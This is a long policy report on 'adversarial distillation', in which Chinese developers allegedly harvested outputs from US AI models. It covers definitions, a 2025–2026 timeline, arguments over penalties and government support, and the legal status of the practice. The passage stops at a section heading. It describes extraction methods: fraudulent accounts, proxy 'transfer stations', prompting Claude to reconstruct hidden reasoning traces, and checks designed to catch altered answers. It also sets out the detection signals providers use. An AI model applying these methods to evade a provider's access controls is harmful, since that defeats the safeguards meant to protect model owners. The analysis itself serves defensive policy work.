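# Defending US AI models against distillation by Chinese developers: what companies can do and what falls to government

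## What model distillation is and how the dispute arose

Distillation is a method of training one AI model (the "student") on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the "teacher"). AI companies routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute arose in 2025 and 2026, when American companies and then the US government accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a very large scale, through disguised accounts and against the owners' rules.

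Suppose a developer has a mediocre coding model and wants a better one. It writes 10,000 programming problems and sends them to a strong model through the API, the interface through which customers' software puts requests to a model and receives answers. It stores the 10,000 programs that come back, runs them, throws out those that fail, and trains its own model on the rest. Training here means adjusting the student, a little at a time, so that the teacher's solution becomes a more probable response to the problem. If the teacher answered problem $x$ with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ (a token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word), the developer adjusts the student to reduce

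$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student assigns to each token of the teacher's answer, given the problem and the answer so far. Over thousands of examples the student also improves on problems that were never in the set, which is the point of the exercise.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published an example of distillation. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive query and reuse the answer many times.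 The Shanghai researchers warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### Four uses of another company's model

Developers can do more with a stronger model than imitate its answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes four uses, which enter training at different points. In pre-training, a model acquires broad knowledge by learning to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer refines the model, mainly by supervised fine-tuning (the model learns to imitate good solutions, as in the coding example) and reinforcement learning (the model attempts hard problems, and training reinforces whatever led to success).

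- Synthetic data: the teacher writes new training material, such as problems, scenarios and worked tasks. Developers can feed it in at any stage, from pre-training onwards.
- Reasoning traces: these are the step-by-step working that a model produces before its answer. They go into pre-training or supervised fine-tuning, so that the student learns the working along with the result.
- Data cleaning: the teacher goes through material the developer already has and picks out duplicates, junk and mistakes. This happens before pre-training, and again before fine-tuning, where the mistakes worth finding are subtler.
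- Grading: the teacher marks the student's own attempts, and the marks serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Almost any model can confirm that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable one to judge whether a whole codebase has survived translation into another programming language.

Many US developers hide their models' reasoning traces for this reason, and distillers look for ways around that. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, that showed Anthropic's model Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric.

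Cleaning and grading stretch the ordinary definition of distillation somewhat, because much of a student model's improvement may come from Claude's judgement even if it never trains on a sentence Claude wrote. Both practices also look innocent, since many firms use a strong model to grade a weaker one's work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, acknowledges in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* that every method the brief describes has benign uses.

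### Why a company cannot lock its answers away

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model, alter it and build on it without asking the owner. The owner never needs to show customers the weights, so it can guard them like any other secret. CNAS notes that US companies have spent heavily on protecting them through cybersecurity and programmes against disloyal insiders.

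None of that spending stops distillation, because a distiller doesn't need an insider or a break-in. It sends requests and receives answers as any customer does, though perhaps under a false name. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* describes a different kind of case from 2024, in which the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Google had never offered those secrets to anyone, whereas a distiller collects answers that an AI company sells. The company can hide reasoning traces, turn away customers it suspects and limit how much each one buys, but it can't withhold the answers themselves and stay in business.

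The distiller also gets less than a thief of weights would, because it obtains only text and still needs its own base model and the chips to train it. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the student's quality depends partly on how many outputs the distiller can collect and partly on how much computing power it has. The text also contains less information than an owner has when it distils its own model. An owner can train the student on the teacher's internal activations, or on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token, whereas an outsider usually sees only the token that was chosen. So distillation cannot reproduce a leading model in full or remove the need for advanced chips, and the dispute is partly about how much it does achieve.

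### Permitted and adversarial distillation

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Some companies shrink their own models, as Black Forest Labs did with its premium image generator. Others distil under licence, using tools OpenAI sells to businesses for training custom versions of its models. Open research also relies on the technique. The Allen Institute for AI used it for Olmo 3, and The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* lists Stanford's Alpaca model among the first demonstrations that it works.

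Permission separates these cases from the disputed ones. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without its consent. China's Commerce Ministry responds that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, including by American companies, and that Washington is applying a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). This doesn't answer the American complaint, because US officials agree that the technique is legitimate and object to how Chinese companies got access. The ministry's claim that the accusations lack a legal basis is stronger, because distillation itself is not illegal and the rules the Chinese companies broke are largely the American companies' own.

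Definitions of the forbidden practice differ in scope. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as extracting capabilities from US systems at scale, through unauthorized access, to build models for a foreign adversary or for entities under its jurisdiction or direction. All of these conditions must hold. The Frontier Model Forum's looser definition describes malicious actors who train on a model's outputs, often in breach of its terms, and copy its capabilities without necessarily copying its safety measures. It does not specify a minimum scale or a country.

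The third definition is in H.R. 8283, a bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Its term is "model extraction attack": the unauthorized extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to build or improve another model, by queries that do any one of the following:

- get around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
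- use fraudulent or unauthorized credentials
- break terms that specifically prohibit training other models on the outputs

The bill sets no minimum size for an attack, and it lets investigators infer the purpose of queries from their volume, timing and coordination. It uses a separate term, "entity of concern", for the attacker. CNAS describes such an entity as one with links to a country of concern, chiefly China or Russia, but the bill as introduced also includes any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack.

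A French start-up that harvested Claude's answers through fake accounts would fall outside CNAS's definition but inside the bill's. The Shanghai researchers, with their 5,000 answers, would probably fall below the threshold CNAS set to exclude minor violations, but the bill would count them as attackers if OpenAI's terms prohibited what they did. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that otherwise views the bill favorably, objects that its definition is too broad because it relies so heavily on terms of service. That seems right, at least about the third item on the list, since a company could expand what counts as an attack on its models by editing its own terms. The sponsor, Representative Huizenga of Michigan, nevertheless kept the wording when he offered the measure again in June as the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

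Officials sometimes go beyond all of these definitions. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot AI allegedly distilled. OpenAI gives that model's weights away under a permissive licence, so distilling it is not adversarial under any of the three definitions.

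The definitions more or less all involve access that the provider has forbidden. In this report, "adversarial distillation", or "extraction", means distillation that uses such access at scale. The scale condition comes from CNAS, but this report leaves out CNAS's condition about foreign adversaries.

### From DeepSeek R1 to the measures of November 2026

The dispute took a little under two years to move from suspicion of one company to formal accusations against six.

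- Early 2025: DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and suspicion soon arose that it had trained the model partly on American outputs.
- 16 April 2025: the House select committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report to which CNAS refers readers on the company's ties to the Chinese state.
- 12 February 2026: OpenAI wrote to the same committee of evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", in words that Defense One (2026) quoted.
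- 12 February 2026: Google disclosed a campaign to extract reasoning traces from its Gemini models, without saying who was behind it.
- 23 February 2026: Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- 6 April 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet announced that they would share information about such campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).
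- 22 April 2026: the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced H.R. 8283, a step that Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* treats as half of an emerging US response.
- 23 April 2026: the other half came when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued the memorandum NSTM-4, which accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation.
- June 2026: Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that an interagency panel had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, and that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing.
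- July 2026: US Commerce officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but, by AsiaOne's account, made no concrete commitments.
- 8 September 2026: the NSA, CISA and FBI issued the joint advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.
- 9 September 2026: China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them.
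- 16 November 2026: the US Commerce Department announced a rule against Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, which Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes.
- 24 November 2026: the department put Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, on the Entity List.

The original suspicion about R1 is less well documented than this sequence might suggest. The joint advisory dates DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024 and connects it with R1 and another model, V3. But it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models DeepSeek distilled for them between late 2024 and mid-2025, and those two came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may well have used them for later updates, but they came out too late to have gone into the version of R1 that caused the alarm.

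The November chip rule concerns computing power, and the listing of Apex rests on suspicions that chips were reaching China through Southeast Asia (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). Neither measure is a penalty for distillation. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted any chips (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, 2026).

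Still, by the end of that month Chinese developers were feeling pressure from both distillation safeguards and the chip rule. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model in November but did not. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, and who expected the chip rule to push the release into 2027 if it disrupted training. OpenAI and Anthropic could build the safeguards themselves, but only the Commerce Department could impose the rule.

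## The case for government action, by penalties or by support

Almost everyone who takes the distillation campaigns seriously thinks that American companies should defend their models and that the government should help, but they disagree about what kind of help. Several think-tank and legal analysts want the government to punish the developers that distil, along with the businesses that get them access, because they doubt that defences alone will deter a determined developer. The alternative is for companies to remain mainly responsible for defence while the government supplies intelligence, advice and legal room to cooperate. Few people have argued for this approach at length, but it describes fairly well what the US government did about distillation between April and early December 2026.

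### Making distillation expensive

The most concise case for penalties is *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS calls the industry's defences necessary but insufficient, and gives three reasons.

The first reason for government action is military. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed more than 9,000 requests for proposals that China's armed forces issued in 2023 and 2024. It found that the armed forces were seeking AI for their operations, including DeepSeek's models. The Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, found that DeepSeek models were being used in Chinese military and public-security settings. IAPS concludes that distillation is a matter for the government.

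That seems right, but IAPS set out to show that the companies' defences fall short, and this doesn't show it. It also leaves open how much distillation improved the models that the Chinese military wants. IAPS concedes that a teacher model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a student model's earlier training and don't always help, but it still asks for a precautionary response.

IAPS's second reason carries most of the weight. The Chinese companies presumably knew that they were breaking the rules, and went ahead because the expected cost was trivial next to the value of what they got. An inequality makes this easier to inspect. A developer that doesn't care about terms of service will run a campaign if

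$$B > C + pF$$

where $B$ is what the outputs are worth to its own model, $C$ is the cost of getting them (accounts, resellers, engineers' time), $p$ is the chance that the campaign brings a penalty, and $F$ is the size of the penalty. With $F$ close to zero, a higher $p$ makes no difference. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, published in March 2026, describes the same imbalance (high expected benefit, near-zero expected cost) and dismisses private defences as triage.

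IAPS goes too far when it says that only penalties can change this calculation. A company that bans accounts quickly raises $C$, and one that gives suspected distillers worse answers lowers $B$. To support its claim, IAPS would need evidence that companies can't change either one enough.

A "transfer station" is a grey-market reseller that passes customers' requests to US models while hiding who sent them. CNAS found that one large station, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" alongside its ordinary operating expenses. Bans had thus become a predictable cost of business, which CloseAI can presumably pass on to its customers. The same could happen with a small penalty. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* describes a report in which House investigators warned that exporters, brokers and service providers treat manageable fines as "a tolerable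 cost of doing business".

The third reason is that transfer stations earn more as their traffic grows, so they profit from what AI companies want to stop, and no AI company controls them. IAPS calls this a market and coordination failure. When Anthropic bans a reseller's Claude accounts, the reseller can replace them and keep selling access to other companies' models. Putting the reseller out of business would benefit every American developer, but no single developer can do it.

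As an example, IAPS cites Anthropic's February figures and attributes 20,000 of the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to a single proxy network. Anthropic reported only that one network had managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, and did not say that all of them were among the 24,000. If IAPS is right, one operator supplied about five-sixths of the accounts in that month's biggest disclosure and would be an obvious first target for sanctions or prosecution.

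Companies can take some action against resellers themselves. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. CNAS cites the case to show how limited enforcement is, since the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and IAPS's Bearman nevertheless recommend more such lawsuits. They also want companies to verify the identity of high-volume customers, slow down suspicious accounts and get better at spotting traffic from restricted countries. They favour sanctions too, so supporting penalties doesn't require believing that companies have done all they can.

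### Nobody has the whole set of tools

CNAS reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of the market. It argues that no single actor has enough visibility, authority or incentive to counter distillation alone. Its account of who can see what, and what holds each of them back, comes to roughly this:

| Actor | What it can see | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Nearly everything on their own service | They see little elsewhere, and legal doubts slow the sharing of evidence |
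| Cloud providers | Nearly everything sent to the models they host | They promise customers privacy, and their business doesn't depend on any one model staying ahead |
| Routing services (legal intermediaries that give customers one connection to many companies' models) | Information that would identify the customer behind a request | They earn by volume and have no obligation to pass the information on |
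| Transfer stations | Anything from full requests to very little, depending on their role | Concealment is what they sell |
| US government | Intelligence about foreign actors, but not the detailed traffic | It depends on companies for that detail |

Cloud providers are in an awkward position. They host Claude and GPT models but also offer open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, so they can do well whether US or Chinese developers are ahead.

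This is a good argument for combining the companies' evidence with the government's powers. But it doesn't establish that the government has to punish anyone, since the government could also close part of the gap by giving companies intelligence and resolving the legal doubts. CNAS proposes both support and penalties. It recommends measures to help American firms share signals of a campaign, and sanctions that would start with the intermediaries. For the Chinese developers, the sanctions would at first only bar American firms from serving them, then block them fully if they carried on.

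Just Security's March article proposes a similar escalation, starting with the Entity List, and stresses that the aim is to change conduct. Each step should come with conditions for reversing it, such as verifiable commitments to end the campaigns and dismantle the fraudulent accounts. These conditions matter because $F$ in the inequality above deters distillation only if stopping changes it. A developer that expects to stay under sanctions whatever it does has no reason to give up distillation, and perhaps more reason to rely on it.

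### What the companies want from Washington

The best-known victims have asked for less than this, at least in public. In a February memo to the House select committee, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, OpenAI complained of DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs. OpenAI has suggested government measures including sharing intelligence and developing best practices for defence. According to Just Security's March article, these might reduce the scale of the campaigns but are defensive and would deter nobody.

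Anthropic wrote in February that "no company can solve this alone" and called for a coordinated response from industry, cloud providers and policymakers. It already supported export controls on chips, and it linked the distillation campaigns to them because distilling at scale also takes advanced chips.

By June, Anthropic was reporting a larger campaign and making more specific requests. In a letter dated 10 June, it told the chair and ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Euronext. According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, Anthropic wanted Congress to tighten limits on China's access to American computing power and to clarify antitrust rules so that American labs could exchange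 information about attacks.

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might reach $1 trillion. Jay Ritter, an expert on such offerings, told the magazine that the Alibaba affair could make Anthropic look strategically important, but that doubts about its future profits would probably matter more to investors. Chip controls would help with those doubts whether or not they reduced distillation, because they also slow Chinese competitors that have never used Claude. Neither of Anthropic's requests would require the company itself to do anything.

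The accusation against Alibaba may still be true, and the NSA, CISA and FBI made their own in September. Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason to be careful about its choice of remedy than to doubt the accusation. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Osmonbekov that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model", so existing export controls don't cover the requests. Restricting chips would make the stolen answers less useful, but the fake accounts could keep collecting them.

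### The government's plan so far

The memorandum NSTM-4, which Michael Kratsios issued on 23 April, is the nearest thing to a statement of the supporting approach. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists four commitments:

1. The government will share information with American AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, including the tactics and the actors involved.
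2. It will enable companies to coordinate better with one another against the campaigns.
3. It will work with industry on best practices for identifying, mitigating and remediating large-scale distillation.
4. It will explore measures to hold foreign actors accountable.

The first three are offers of help. The fourth is about penalties, but Kratsios committed the administration only to "explore" them.

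In June President Trump signed a broader memorandum on AI and national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI, including from malicious distillation. The partnerships are voluntary and may cover threat intelligence, exercises in which the partners attack a system to find its weak points, staff vetting, data-centre security, and technical support like that given to defence contractors.

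The joint advisory that NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September contains the harshest official account of the campaigns. The agencies described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and called for a coordinated response that would include the government and allied nations. But the three immediate actions they recommended were all for American AI companies to take.

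- Detect and mitigate campaigns. Companies should look for anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. The agencies single out new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, traffic on the scale of a large enterprise, and usage out of proportion to the subscription behind it (a sign that a whole team is sharing one person's plan).
- Change the answers. When a company suspects distillation, it should subtly alter its model's responses so that they are worth less as training data.
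- Share intelligence. Model developers, cloud platforms and intermediaries should compare what they see, so that a campaign spread across several of them becomes visible.

In the inequality, detection raises $C$ when a company acts on it, altered answers lower $B$, and sharing makes both easier. None of the three changes $F$. Lowering $B$ with altered answers may be harder than it sounds, since the agencies also report that the Chinese companies run quality checks designed to catch such countermeasures.

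This list is not a full theory of what government should do. Agencies write cybersecurity advisories to tell system owners how to protect their systems, so one would expect the recommendations to address companies. No official document in the series claims that penalties are unnecessary, and by June a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, before the administration held back. Still, the government ended up offering support without imposing penalties. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), the government had taken no Entity List action over distillation by mid-October, and the November listing of Alibaba's subsidiary Apex concerned chips.

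### Why the companies might be the right ones to do it

This division of labour has better reasons behind it than official caution. The first is that the companies own the logs. CNAS finds that a developer can see nearly everything about a request made through its own API, including the content, the account, the network it came from and the customer's past behaviour. The government sees this information only if the company shares it.

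Companies can also act much faster than the government. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic can respond to such a change the same day. H.R. 8283, the House bill on model extraction, would give the executive branch 180 days to determine who the attackers are and another 30 to report to Congress. Sanctions on that timetable might eventually punish MiniMax, but it would already have used the answers it collected to train a model.

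It's also hard to see why taxpayers should cover the cost when AI companies choose to check their customers very little. The companies keep the revenue from selling access, and letting customers sign up within minutes helps them grow faster, though it also admits more impostors. Wildeford and Bearman compare the customer checks they want with banks' checks against money laundering, which the banks largely fund themselves.

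Government support could also weaken the companies' incentive to invest in their own defenses. People take less care when someone else will bear the loss, which economists call moral hazard. If OpenAI expected the NSA to find fraudulent accounts on its service, it would have less reason to employ people to find them. CNAS thinks the incentive is strong at present, because enabling a competitor costs a developer more than it earns from the distiller's traffic.

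The moral hazard argument seems sound, but it is a stronger case against support than against penalties. Free intelligence and technical help from the government can replace work that a company would otherwise have paid for. Sanctions on Moonshot wouldn't compensate Anthropic, which would still lose business to every distiller that got past its defenses. NSPM-11 may reflect this concern, since it limits joint security research to work "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". It puts no such limit on the other kinds of help.

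If companies must bear the entire cost of defence, they may also spend too little on it. Suppose a new defence would cost a developer $50 million a year and save it $30 million in lost business, while sparing other American companies and the public another $100 million in harm. (These figures are invented.) The developer would sensibly decline it, although the country would be $80 million better off with it. Something like this probably happens in practice, because the harm from a stronger Chinese military doesn't appear in any company's accounts, and because, as CNAS notes, once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil them from its model.

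Companies should probably pay for most of the defence, but they may not spend enough without some outside pressure. Banks, for example, check their customers partly because the law requires it. IAPS's proposal is a small step towards such pressure. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop minimum defensive standards, mainly to help smaller providers, cloud platforms and intermediaries that lack the expertise to protect themselves.

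### Whether detection is enough without punishment

In the Lawfare commentary *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) agreed with the April plan's diagnosis but was "underwhelmed" by the plan itself. He thought its commitments resembled the ineffective measures the United States had taken against 20 years of Chinese intellectual-property theft, and he mocked the State Department's contribution, a formal protest to Beijing. He granted that the plan was reasonable and would make some difference, but he expected China's labs to commit fully to getting around any American barriers because AI is so important.

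The historical comparison is a fair warning but not conclusive. Victims of earlier theft often discovered it after the secrets had been taken, whereas an AI company handles every request and can refuse to answer. Better information about the attacker should therefore help more here than it did in many of the cases Uren has in mind.

The silence about chip controls disappointed him most, because he considers them the government's most effective tool. He reports that DeepSeek released its V4 model late, after failing to train it on Huawei's chips and returning to Nvidia's. Unlike sanctions on distillers, chip controls would limit what Chinese developers can do with the answers, and would apply to all of them, whether or not anyone had caught them distilling. The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres partly addressed his complaint.

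A later Just Security article, by the same writer as the March one, was more favorable to the plan. A threat that the president may or may not carry out gives the government something to bargain with, which an automatic penalty would not. But the government can also bargain the threat away. Uren suspected that Trump's approaching meeting with Xi Jinping explained the silence about chips, and the administration later held back the DeepSeek listing for a similar reason. A developer watching this would have had good reason to think that $F$ was still close to zero.

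The two sides disagree about whether better detection, and the blocking it allows, can be enough without punishment. In April, according to Axios, Kratsios gave one reason to think it might be when he argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as methods of detecting distillation improve. A developer that relies on answers from American models falls behind when it loses access to them, even if no government fines it. It keeps what it has already trained into its models but has to find another way to make the next one. Supporters of penalties reply that developers won't lose access, because new accounts replace banned ones within hours.

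The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether companies' safeguards are enough without penalties. Anthropic announced new detection systems and stricter checks in February, but the Alibaba campaign that began two months later produced more exchanges than the three earlier campaigns combined. Yet better safeguards were reportedly part of the reason Z.AI failed to release its flagship model in November, when no Chinese developer had yet been sanctioned for distillation. The case for penalties will weaken if more such delays follow as safeguards spread, but it will become much stronger if the campaigns simply move to whichever American model has the weakest defences.

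## The case against government action

Most critics of government action accept that Chinese developers have used fake accounts to reach American models, and want it stopped. They object to particular remedies, especially new property rights in model outputs and restrictions on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The main exception is the Chinese government, which denies the accusation.

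### Acting before the evidence is in

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers don't yet know how much distillation adds to the threat they want to stop. It might substantially improve models near the frontier or mainly help small ones. Sokhansanj cites Anthropic's February disclosure, which attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the total, yet its models are among China's most powerful. He suggests that DeepSeek may have done little more than what Elon Musk described as normal when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI: "Generally AI companies distill other AI companies."

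Sokhansanj therefore wants further study first, perhaps by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI could find out whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, whether safeguards survive it, whether open-weight models already offer the same help, and which kinds of access matter most. If the results were alarming, he would accept stronger measures.

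The DeepSeek comparison is weak. Anthropic could count only the exchanges with Claude that it had detected and traced. The September advisory, which came out after Sokhansanj's article, also accuses DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to their value. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 in 2024 made large gains in mathematics with about 5,000 of its answers, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are thirty times as many.

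His wider point still holds, though. If Alibaba ran the campaign that Anthropic reported in June, it presumably found Claude's answers commercially valuable, but a better coding assistant isn't necessarily more useful as a weapon. The September advisory also doesn't answer the questions Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study.

If the government waits, Chinese developers will keep whatever they train into their models in the meantime. Whether this matters more than the risk of a bad rule depends partly on how easily the government could undo the rule. Congress would find it hard to take back a property right in model outputs once companies relied on it, whereas an agency can easily stop sharing intelligence. So there is a good argument for delaying new property rights, but a fairly weak one for delaying help to companies in finding fake accounts.

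Sokhansanj supports that help anyway. He wants the government to share threat information, clarify antitrust law so that companies can cooperate, and help build cases against people who evade access controls. He also accepts that sanctions might be useful, though more as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation.

### Whether distillation is unlawful

Most commercial providers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). If a customer does it anyway, the provider can close the account and sue for its losses, but a breach of contract isn't theft and ordinarily isn't a crime. Sokhansanj points out that if every breach of terms of service counted as theft, the concept of theft would have no limit.

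Even a suit for breach of contract might fail. Henderson and Lemley (2025) stress in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that a contract binds only the parties to it. If a reseller collects Claude's answers and sells them to Moonshot, Moonshot has promised Anthropic nothing unless it opened its own account.

Contract claims also arise under state law, and the federal Copyright Act preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. In the closest precedent, the website Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions of song lyrics, in breach of its terms of service. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and in 2022 the federal appeals court in New York rejected the contract claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law. Henderson and Lemley call this "almost exactly the same scenario as knowledge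 distillation". The appeals court in Chicago took the opposite view of such contracts in 1996, and many courts follow it, so the outcome could depend on where an AI company sued.

A copyright suit would probably go worse. American copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office won't register work that a machine produces without creative input from a person. OpenAI's terms also assign all its rights in the output, "if any", to the user, so it would be suing over rights that it had given away and probably never had. Anthropic assigns its rights only to users who comply with its terms, so a distiller might not receive them, but Anthropic probably has no copyright in the output either.

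The companies have a better chance under trade secret law, although no court has yet applied it to distillation. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights easily qualify. Outputs are harder to protect, because the company sends them to anyone with an account and the law generally allows reverse engineering (buying a product and studying it to learn how it works).

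Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, finds support for the companies in a 2020 case, *Compulife v. Newman*. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court held that collecting millions by bot could be an improper way to acquire the underlying database. Tishler thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to adversarial distillation. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* adds that the reverse engineering defense protects someone who owns a product outright, whereas an API customer has accepted conditions.

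Sokhansanj replies that *Compulife* involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. Another difference is that someone who collected enough of Compulife's quotes had rebuilt part of its database, while a distiller collects answers that mostly didn't exist until it asked for them and uses them to train a model with different weights. To find for Anthropic, a court would probably have to accept that Claude's general ability is itself the trade secret.

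OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, tried a similar legal theory in February 2025, when it accused a Canadian competitor of using manipulative prompts to extract trade secrets from its model, according to an article published by Rutgers. Sokhansanj says a suit like this, apparently the same one, settled before the court reached the merits.

If the sceptics are right, American companies can do little to protect their outputs in court. That is a better argument for government action than against it, because Congress can prohibit conduct that is lawful today. Some of the conduct may already be unlawful, since Sokhansanj thinks that using false identities and proxies could violate federal computer-misuse law. Henderson and Lemley themselves want statutes, rather than companies' terms, to separate good uses of AI from bad ones.

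They would have more reason to object to a statute that simply enforced the terms. H.R. 8283 comes close to this by counting a breach of an anti-training term as an attack. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) warns more generally that AI providers can use fine print to settle questions that policymakers are still debating. The bill would be easier to defend without the test based on companies' terms.

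### The accusers' own training data

American AI companies trained their models on text from billions of web pages, generally without asking permission. Many defend this in court as fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, yet their terms forbid others to learn from their models. Henderson and Lemley call this an "uncomfortable asymmetry".

Anthropic's accusations in February also met with scepticism online, according to *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The article noted that Anthropic had recently reached a $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of downloading their books in bulk from pirate libraries. Anthropic paid about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

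This argument is hard to rebut if the question is who deserves sympathy, but it has much less bearing on whether the government should act. If distilled models strengthen China's military, they do so whether or not Anthropic paid the authors whose work it trained on, and the people put at risk had no say in Anthropic's choice of training data.

The objection matters more when the companies ask for protection on grounds of fairness. OpenAI complains that DeepSeek is free-riding on its work. A novelist whose book went into OpenAI's training data could say the same of OpenAI. OpenAI denies that the novelist has a right to stop others from training on the book, so it's hard to see why Congress should give OpenAI that right over its own outputs.

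The authors' lawsuit against Anthropic suggests a way to treat everyone alike. In June 2025 a federal court in California found that training on books was highly transformative and so could be fair use, but it allowed the claims about pirated copies to proceed. The court thus considered how Anthropic used the books separately from how it got them. If lawmakers treated distillation in the same way, they would penalise the use of fake accounts to obtain a model's answers, but not training on those answers. This is more or less the rule Sokhansanj recommends, and Anthropic has in effect already paid $1.5 billion under it, though one trial court's ruling in a case that later settled is a weak precedent.

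The companies' own scraping may also help explain why they have turned to the federal government instead of suing. Henderson and Lemley point out that an AI company that enforced its terms against a competitor would strengthen the position of every website whose terms it had broken. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist gave Caixin Global a simpler explanation, that neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

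### Costs to researchers, small companies and open models

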